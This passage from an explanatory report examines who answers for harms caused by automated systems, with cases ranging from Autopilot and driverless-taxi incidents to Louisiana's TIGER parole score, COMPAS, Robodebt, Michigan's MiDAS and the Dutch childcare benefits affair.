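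The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages by about $70 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The three states argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. 快科技 also reported that a bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems had stalled in a Florida Senate committee in March.

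Tesla has settled several other cases before a jury could hear them. One arose from a 2023 crash in California, when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, partly because of the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements about it. The terms are confidential. Such a settlement costs the company money but spares it a public explanation, which is half of what accountability in Bovens's sense requires.

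Not every crash involving Autopilot belongs in this group, and data from the car can show whether the software was at fault. After a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Cars with nobody to ticket

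When a vehicle has no human driver, there is no operator to blame, so regulators have to deal with the company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not told officials clearly about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, so its most serious legal trouble came from how it reported the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

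Waymo's most prominent safety problem has been school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation the next month. A recall of this kind updates the software across the whole fleet. Because the cars all run the same software, a mistake in it also affects every car until someone corrects it.

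In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. State law allowed parking tickets for driverless cars, but citations for moving offences went to a driver. Since 1 July 2026, under a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

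Unlike a speeding ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine under the statute. Its effect depends on the department, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit. That could be a far heavier penalty than a fine, but only if officials notice a pattern and act on it.

### Moving the driver's duties to a company

Britain has changed the driver's legal role. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

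Some of these cars will still have a person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge also keeps duties other than driving, such as insuring the car. When nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

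Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to prove which line of code failed.

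Most of this still awaits detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and set the second half of 2027 as the target for the full scheme. On that timetable, no British driver can yet rely on the new immunity.

The Act would not have helped Vasquez either, because it protects only people whom the company has told they may look away. A car that needs a person watching the road, ready to intervene, does not meet the Act's definition of self-driving, so the person in the seat of a test car like Uber's is still legally the driver. The same is true of someone using a system like Autopilot.

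## What happens when a risk score settles who may seek parole?

Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez because she could have overruled Uber's software and did not. Louisiana's parole board can no longer overrule a risk score that counts against a prisoner. Parole is release under supervision before a prison sentence ends, and a board traditionally grants or refuses it after hearing the prisoner. Since August 2024, state law has barred the board from paroling anyone whose computer-generated score is above low risk.

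### From a points table to a fitted score

Attempts to predict who will succeed on parole are older than computers. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled from three institutions. He sorted them by 21 facts, such as offence, work record and "social type" (hobo, farm boy and ne'er-do-well, among others), and compared each category's rate of parole violations with the average. A man earned one point for each of his categories with a below-average violation rate. Among men with 16 or more points, under 2% had broken parole, compared with about three quarters of those with four or fewer. Burgess calculated these rates on the same men he had used to pick the favourable categories, which makes any table look more accurate than it will be on new cases. Illinois nevertheless began giving its parole board such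 predictions in the 1930s.

In the 1970s the federal parole authority, which became the US Parole Commission in 1976, adopted a similar table called the Salient Factor Score. The original version awarded up to 11 points across nine items, including earlier convictions, age at first imprisonment, heroin dependence and employment. More points meant lower risk. Officials looked up the score and the seriousness of the offence in a grid that gave the usual range of months to serve. They could depart from that range if they explained why in writing. A prisoner could check the addition by hand, and anyone reviewing the case could read the reasons for a departure.

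Burgess gave every fact the same weight. Modern scores usually find a separate weight for each one by logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a list of facts into a probability. Suppose an invented model uses three facts, each counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

z = −1.4 + 0.9 × (earlier parole revoked) + 0.5 × (first arrest before 18) − 0.4 × (steady job before prison)

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

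The formula on the second line converts any value of z to a number between 0 and 1. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities match as closely as possible what happened to people the prison has already released. A man first arrested at 16, with no steady job and no revoked parole, has a z of −0.9 and a probability of 29%. If an officer had once had this man's parole revoked, z would be 0 and the probability would be 50%.

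An agency then divides the probabilities into bands. If "low" ends at 30%, that single revocation moves the man from low to moderate, even if it happened decades ago. The regression doesn't determine where "low" should end, so someone has to choose the cut-off, as the manager in the invented housing office chose 70.

### A tool for choosing treatment

Louisiana's score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) and the state corrections department built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told the US investigative newsroom ProPublica that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking". The plan was for prisons to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people at highest risk.

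LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that TIGER drew on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 releases. The tool was at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. Co-creator Ed Shihadeh called the form's accuracy "about a coin flip". A researcher working on newer versions said that each went through ten-fold cross-validation, in which analysts divide the records into ten parts, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. This avoids Burgess's mistake of grading a table on the cases used to produce it.

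The accuracy figures come from the developers, and the article does not define them. Of the people Louisiana released in 2019, 39.4% returned to prison within five years, according to the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026). If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, rating everyone in that group safe would have been right 61% of the time. By that measure, the old form was nearly worthless and TIGER was a real improvement, though it still got up to one person in five wrong.

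The state's definition of recidivism also includes returning to prison for breaking supervision rules, for example by missing a curfew or failing a drug test. A model fitted to that record would predict both whether people commit crimes and how they fare under supervision.

### How the rating became a condition

The parole board began using TIGER in 2018, and at first the rating affected how many votes a prisoner needed. Under the earlier law, as marked up in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), a prisoner who had a low-risk rating and met several other conditions needed only two votes from a three-member panel. Everyone else needed all three. A moderate rating therefore made parole harder to get, but did not prevent a prisoner from having a hearing.

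The 2024 law, known as Act 11, turned the requirements for the easier route into requirements for parole itself. Three votes are now necessary in every case, and the prisoner must also meet five conditions:

- no major disciplinary offence in the previous 36 months (the earlier law required 12);
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, where the prison offers them;
- treatment for substance abuse, if applicable;
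- a literacy, education or job-skills programme, or a high school equivalency certificate;
- a low-risk rating from a validated instrument approved by the corrections secretary.

The score is one of five conditions for eligibility, so ProPublica went too far in calling it the "sole measure". But a prisoner can work towards the other four, while most of what goes into TIGER is already in the past: the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier revocation of parole. The tool gives no credit for efforts to reform in prison. A person could complete every class the law requires and remain ineligible because of an arrest at 15.

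The statute doesn't mention TIGER or define "low". It lets the corrections secretary choose the tool, so a change to the tool or its bands could change who is eligible for parole without a vote in the legislature. According to the department, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica reported on the law. Not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude large parts of its prison population automatically.

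### Two men with a moderate rating

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, signed up for drug treatment and taken anger management classes, and he had a clean disciplinary record. His parole hearing was due in September 2024, but two months earlier prison officials told him by letter that his moderate risk rating made him ineligible. Years before, he had violated parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and breaking curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

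Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history. A court had sentenced him in 2012 to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun. The state had revoked his parole twice, and guards had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. But his hearing was in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction and pointed out that he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was possible. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole.

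Allen's success doesn't prove that the score was wrong. Someone with a moderate rating can have a good chance of staying out of prison, and reporters looking for a contrast with Alexander had reason to pick a parolee who had done well. Experts told ProPublica that a tool may correctly predict that 40 people in 100 will reoffend without identifying which 40. At a hearing, the board can look for evidence about the individual that the tool lacks. It found some in 2021, but nobody knows what it would have decided about Alexander.

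### How much of the fall came from the score?

The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the first months after the law took effect on 1 August 2024. Between that date and 13 December, it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. That count is probably the best direct evidence of the score's effect, although it doesn't include anyone officials ruled out before setting a hearing date.

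The table shows hearings and outcomes over a longer period. The figures up to 2024 come from the corrections department's 2026 report. The 2025 figures come from the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report*, which lists three more hearings for 2024 than the department's report does.

| Year | Parole hearings | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,270 | 38% |
| 2019 | 1,682 | 44% |
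| 2021 | 1,331 | 48% |
| 2023 | 763 | 50% |
| 2024 | 340 | 20% |
| 2025 | 391 | 29% |

Hearings had already fallen by more than half between 2019 and 2023, once the board had worked through the cases of the additional nonviolent offenders whom a 2017 law had made eligible. From 2023 to 2024, hearings fell by a further 55%, and the share of successful applicants fell by 60%.

The score can explain only part of the first drop. It removes people before a hearing and leaves those the tool rates safest, so on its own it should have raised the share granted parole. The likelier causes of the lower success rate are the requirement for a unanimous vote and the board's membership. Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned against early release, has appointed five of the seven members. Two of them have voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases, according to a later ProPublica analysis, while the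 chair, whom Landry's predecessor appointed, has done so nearly twice as often. One of those two appointees, Steve Prator, cast the only vote against Tyrone Charles, who was refused parole without an algorithm playing any part. Charles had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20, which detectives had investigated when Prator was their police chief.

The board's report attributes the decline partly to the 2024 laws and partly to the growing proportion of prisoners convicted of violent and sexual offences, whose cases are harder. But that proportion has grown gradually, so it can hardly explain why the success rate fell from 50% to 20% in a year.

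Parole by the board also accounts for only a small share of prison releases in Louisiana, 120 of 12,822 in 2024. Far more, 11,268, came from "good time", credits that shorten a sentence by law and lead to supervised release without a board decision. Many people whose scores bar them from a hearing will leave this way. In the 2025 fiscal year, the board began to review risk information about people due for good-time release to see whether particular conditions of supervision might help them, which is close to the use TIGER's creators intended.

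### The legislators' case and the constitutional objection

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee in February 2024 that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. A score available for every prisoner would be an easy way to sort them. ProPublica replied that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This weakens the claim that the board was overloaded but doesn't disprove it, because the number of hearings doesn't show how many people were waiting for one. Even a backlog would only be a reason to hear low-risk prisoners first, and wouldn't explain why the board should never hear the others.

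The board's report offers a different justification, that legislators deliberately chose to put public safety and victims' trust first. A legislature is entitled to make that argument about whom the state should release. Opponents expect the choice to be expensive. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a projection by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the state's rollback of parole will double its prison population by 2034. The projection covers more than the risk score, since a companion law ended parole, with some exceptions, for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024).

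That companion law strengthens the constitutional objection to the score rule. The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Since most people who offend after the cut-off date cannot seek parole, the score rule applies almost entirely to people who committed their crimes before it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. A law that removes that chance because of a score the prisoner can't lower appears to increase the punishment.

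US Supreme Court decisions from 1995 and 2000 require a prisoner who challenges a new parole rule to show that it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The later case, *Garner v. Jones*, concerned a Georgia rule that let the parole board wait eight years between reviews instead of three. The court gave weight to the board's discretion to review a case sooner. Louisiana's board has no comparable discretion to hear a prisoner with a moderate rating.

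The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, has reached different results on related rules. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes its ruling that Texas may have violated the ex post facto clause by requiring two thirds of the whole board, instead of a simple majority of a panel, to approve parole for people already in prison. In 2013 the court upheld changes that let Louisiana's pardons board refuse a hearing to prisoners seeking a shorter sentence, according to Clarke's *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*. The state can argue that a moderate-risk prisoner never had more than an uncertain chance of parole, and former board members told ProPublica that some of their colleagues already refused everyone with that rating. The Texas ruling seems the closer comparison because it also concerned a stricter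 condition for parole itself. No court appears to have ruled on the score requirement.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Critics of TIGER also expect it to harm Black prisoners disproportionately. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest Black people for it more often. A score that counts drug convictions therefore reflects this difference in arrest rates.

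The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts and corrections agencies use in several states. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. One of them, Brisha Borden, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter at 18. The tool rated her high risk, but she had no new charges two years later. The reporters contrasted her with an older white shoplifter who had convictions for armed robbery. The tool rated him low risk, but he later went to prison for a large theft.

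Individual mistakes prove little about a tool, but COMPAS's error rates also differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. These ratings were false positives. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the reporters had used the wrong measure. It argued that a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a given rating is to reoffend, and that this likelihood was roughly the same for both groups. The COMPAS questionnaire had no question about race, and among people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

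Both sets of figures came from the same data, and both were right. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20% of those it does not flag. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share who reoffend, which is 50% in the first and 30% in the second. The tool must then flag 750 people in the first group, because 60% of 750 is 450 and 20% of the remaining 250 is 50, which add up to the 500 who reoffend. In the second group, it must flag 250.

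| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged | 750 | 250 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

A flag predicts reoffending equally well in both groups, as Northpointe said of COMPAS. But people who will not reoffend are more than four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, the kind of disparity Angwin and colleagues found.

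Better software can reduce the number of errors, but it can't remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the reason in a formula:

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same v but different base rates, their false positive rates or their values of s must differ. In the example, an agency could lower the first group's false positive rate to 14% and keep v at 60%, but the tool would then flag only 107 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Unflagged people, whom the tool rates "low risk", would reoffend at a rate of 48% in that group, compared with 20% in the other.

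Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters more, and the answer should depend on how the tool is used. When Louisiana used TIGER to allocate counselling, a wrongly flagged prisoner received classes he didn't need. Now that the score settles who may seek parole, he loses a chance of release. The formula and its errors may be the same, but a false positive does much more harm. The base rates are also open to question, because they come from arrests, charges or returns to prison. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will rise even if conduct there is no worse.

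### What Wisconsin allowed

Eric Loomis asked a court to decide whether a judge could use COMPAS at all. In 2013 he was accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could check his answers but not how the company weighted them, and the scores described groups of people rather than him as an individual.

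In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, because the judge had other reasons for it and would have imposed it without the scores. But the court ruled that a judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain the factors besides the score that support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data and that some studies have found they may rate minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

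Such warnings may have little effect, since judges do not respond to scores in any simple way. But the Wisconsin court approved COMPAS on the understanding that a person could disregard its score, and Louisiana's statute deliberately rules that out. The ruling does not bind Louisiana, and prisoners who seek parole have weaker procedural rights than defendants awaiting sentence, because the Constitution does not itself entitle anyone to parole. Still, the judge who sentenced Loomis had to give reasons, which a court then reviewed, while Alexander received only a letter.

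### Who can be questioned about a denial?

The letter came from prison officials who had no power to make an exception. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the state law that governs the parole board, members must still consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, but they can't act on any of it if the prisoner's risk rating is moderate. The board schedules a hearing only after the corrections department confirms that the prisoner is eligible, so it can truthfully answer a complaint by saying that it made no decision.

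The corrections department applies the score, and its secretary approves the instrument. The department declined ProPublica's requests for interviews and did not answer questions about how it uses TIGER. TIGER's developers can explain the formula, but they built it for another purpose. McMath also declined an interview. He is answerable for the policy in general because voters can remove him, but they cannot check whether Alexander's rating was right. Alexander, who cannot read or write, dictated to a fellow prisoner that he had no idea how the scores worked.

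A court is the nearest thing to what Bovens calls a forum, and it is hard for prisoners to reach. Louisiana gives them no appeal against a refusal of parole. They can sue over the board's actions, but only in East Baton Rouge, as the state supreme court confirmed in March 2026 in *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden* (FindLaw). A trial judge in New Orleans had ordered a man's release after nearly 50 years in prison, and the supreme court cancelled the order because the judge had no jurisdiction over parole.

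Someone with Alexander's complaint could also try federal court, probably through a civil rights suit. The Louisiana Department of Justice's *Appendix to Brief in Opposition* (2026) reproduces a Fifth Circuit ruling on Samuel Galbraith, whose parole a board member rescinded two days before he was due to be released in 2017. The court noted that prisoners can file such a suit if they want a new hearing under older, more lenient rules. Galbraith wanted his parole back, which required a different procedure with a one-year deadline. He first sued within three months but used the wrong procedure. A federal judge ordered his release in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that order in August 2025, eight years after he first sued, because he had used the right procedure too late and had not gone through the state courts first.

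A prisoner whose score rules out parole can also ask the governor to reduce his sentence, which is called a commutation, and the board expects more people to apply. Four of the five members of the Board of Pardons must vote for an application before it can go to the governor. All five also sit on the parole board, where the prisoner's score legally bars them from releasing him.

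## How do computers choose whom to investigate?

Louisiana uses its score to deny parole hearings to prisoners whom a court has already convicted. Governments also use computers to pick out people whom nobody has yet accused of anything. No welfare office can examine a million claims by hand, and no detective can compare a blurred picture of a shoplifter with every driving licence photo in the state, so software lists the people to look at first. A name on the list is only a lead, a reason to ask questions. But if the agency stops a benefit, raises a debt or makes an arrest before asking any, it is treating the lead as a verdict, which stands until the person gets it reversed.

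### Matching, scoring and recognising

Database matching compares two sets of records about the same people. The program links each person's entries through a shared detail, such as a tax number, and reports any disagreement. For example, a man may have told the benefits office that he earned nothing in May, while his employer reported paying him that month. He may have lied, but he may also share a name with someone else, or the two records may cover different periods. Neither database contains the reason for the difference, so someone has to investigate.

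Suspicion scoring ranks people by how closely they resemble those whom investigators caught before. An agency can build the score the same way as a parole score, using past findings of fraud or error as the outcome to predict. Those findings are usually few and cover only the people whom someone chose to investigate. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that because fraud is uncommon, programmers lack good data on it, and their tools produce many false positives and miss many real cases.

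Facial recognition turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers. Engineers train the software so that two photos of one person produce similar lists. In a police search, the program compares the list from a crime scene image with those from millions of stored photos and returns the closest, each with a similarity score. A score of 93% measures how alike two lists are, not the probability that the photos show the same person. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, the search may return whichever innocent person looks most like him. Number plate readers use a simpler version of the technique, reading the characters on a plate and looking them up.

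### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. Its detector catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants. Only about 15% of the 58,500 people flagged are guilty.

The supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,500 people correctly. A program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. The useful figure for an investigator is the share of flagged people who are guilty:

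share guilty = (b × s) / [(b × s) + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of fraud the detector catches, and f is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. Only the base rate changes in the next table.

| Claimants committing fraud | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
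| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

If 1% of people are guilty, the agency would have to cut the share of honest people it flags from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the people on its list to be guilty.

The list is still valuable, because about one in six or seven files on it would turn out to be fraud, compared with one in a hundred files chosen at random. This is the main argument for such tools, but it depends on somebody checking the files. At half an hour each, 58,500 files would occupy about 18 people for a year. An agency under pressure to save money may prefer to write to everyone on the list and make them prove that they are honest.

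### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. The scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people. The program took a person's income from tax records, averaged it by fortnight over a period, often a whole year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

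A hypothetical claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while out of work. The tax office had a record of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. The program therefore calculated a debt as if she had concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Both records were accurate, but the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

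Before Robodebt, officials already used mismatches to select about 20,000 files a year, according to the overview of the 2023 Royal Commission report reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made employers supply details. Robodebt was meant to carry out 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients now had to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't produce evidence the department accepted, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, which could include a 10% penalty.

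Some of the evidence was five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the designers had good reason to expect that averaging would become the normal method. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

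Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who weren't entitled to it. Some recipients had been overpaid. The later court settlement has a category for people whose debts, properly recalculated, were at least as large as the amount the government had collected from them. The Department of Social Services also had a 2017 legal opinion that averaging was permissible as a last resort, when a person hadn't provided information. But the opinion cited no statute or case, and the department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of why the 2014 warning no longer applied.

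The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that averaging was unlawful. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. With documents that the Royal Commission uncovered, claimants could then argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share it.

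### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its power to obtain documents and question ministers let it reconstruct how a proposal that needed new legislation got through Cabinet without any. The paper given to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. One of the commission's 57 recommendations was for a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

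In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who accounted for 25 of the breaches. Neither could be penalised because both had left their posts. Four people who still worked for the government faced reprimands, fines or demotions, although one retired before the penalty took effect.

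The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, who included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the proposal's development and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

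This unusually full account of who did what came more than a decade after the first pilots. The two findings of corruption concern what officials told colleagues and a watchdog, not the decision to make recipients disprove a debt.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar averaging mistake, and its software went on to infer dishonesty. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment benefits in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a person's earnings over every week of a three-month period, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks. When this produced a discrepancy, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply.

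A federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw) that some answers, or no answer at all, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The finding became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to expect a letter. The penalties were 400% of the alleged overpayment, according to Gilman (2026) in *Code and Consequences*, and more than a thousand of the people accused went bankrupt.

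Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results of the state's review of MiDAS. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. Together that is about 44,000 wrongful findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. The best-known figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

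The 85% happens to equal the share of false flags in the invented example of a million claimants. In Michigan, though, the rarity of fraud was only one cause of the errors. The software also got people's weekly income wrong and treated an unanswered letter as evidence of intent.

The agency said in its defence that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't owed but hadn't meant to cheat. That distinction is fair, because fraud requires intent, which a mismatch can't establish. But the defence is hard to reconcile with the agency's own interim figures. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) linked 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaged quarterly wages. These figures covered only some of the cases, so both statements could be true, but averaging may have produced many of the supposed overpayments.

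Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The new head of unemployment insurance promised in 2017 to fix the problems and "not to place blame". The courts didn't hold individuals responsible either. In June 2023 the appeals court ruled that two supervisors had qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects US officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took their money. The court didn't decide whether that procedure was illegal, but no earlier ruling had established that it was.

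### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications and choose which ones officials should check. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who opened a high-scoring file did not see what had produced the score. The authority could stop the allowance while it investigated, before anyone had established that there was a mistake.

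The law made this much worse because officials and courts read it as all or nothing. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the year's childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials also labelled the parent a deliberate cheat, they refused the usual repayment plan. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

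The usual early estimate was that the authority had wrongly pursued about 26,000 parents, but later reviews recognised many more. The risk model did not select all of them. Some of the best-known victims used childcare agencies that officials suspected of fraud, and the authority stopped payments to the agencies' clients as a group. Many legislators, judges and investigators therefore share responsibility for the affair, which short accounts often blame on an algorithm.

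The authority defended the citizenship factor on the grounds that a foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence. The Dutch data protection regulator accepted that officials had to check residence but found that using nationality as a sign of risk was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. In early January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The whole government resigned on 15 January, and the state promised each victim at least €30,000. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election in March and also led the next government.

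### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

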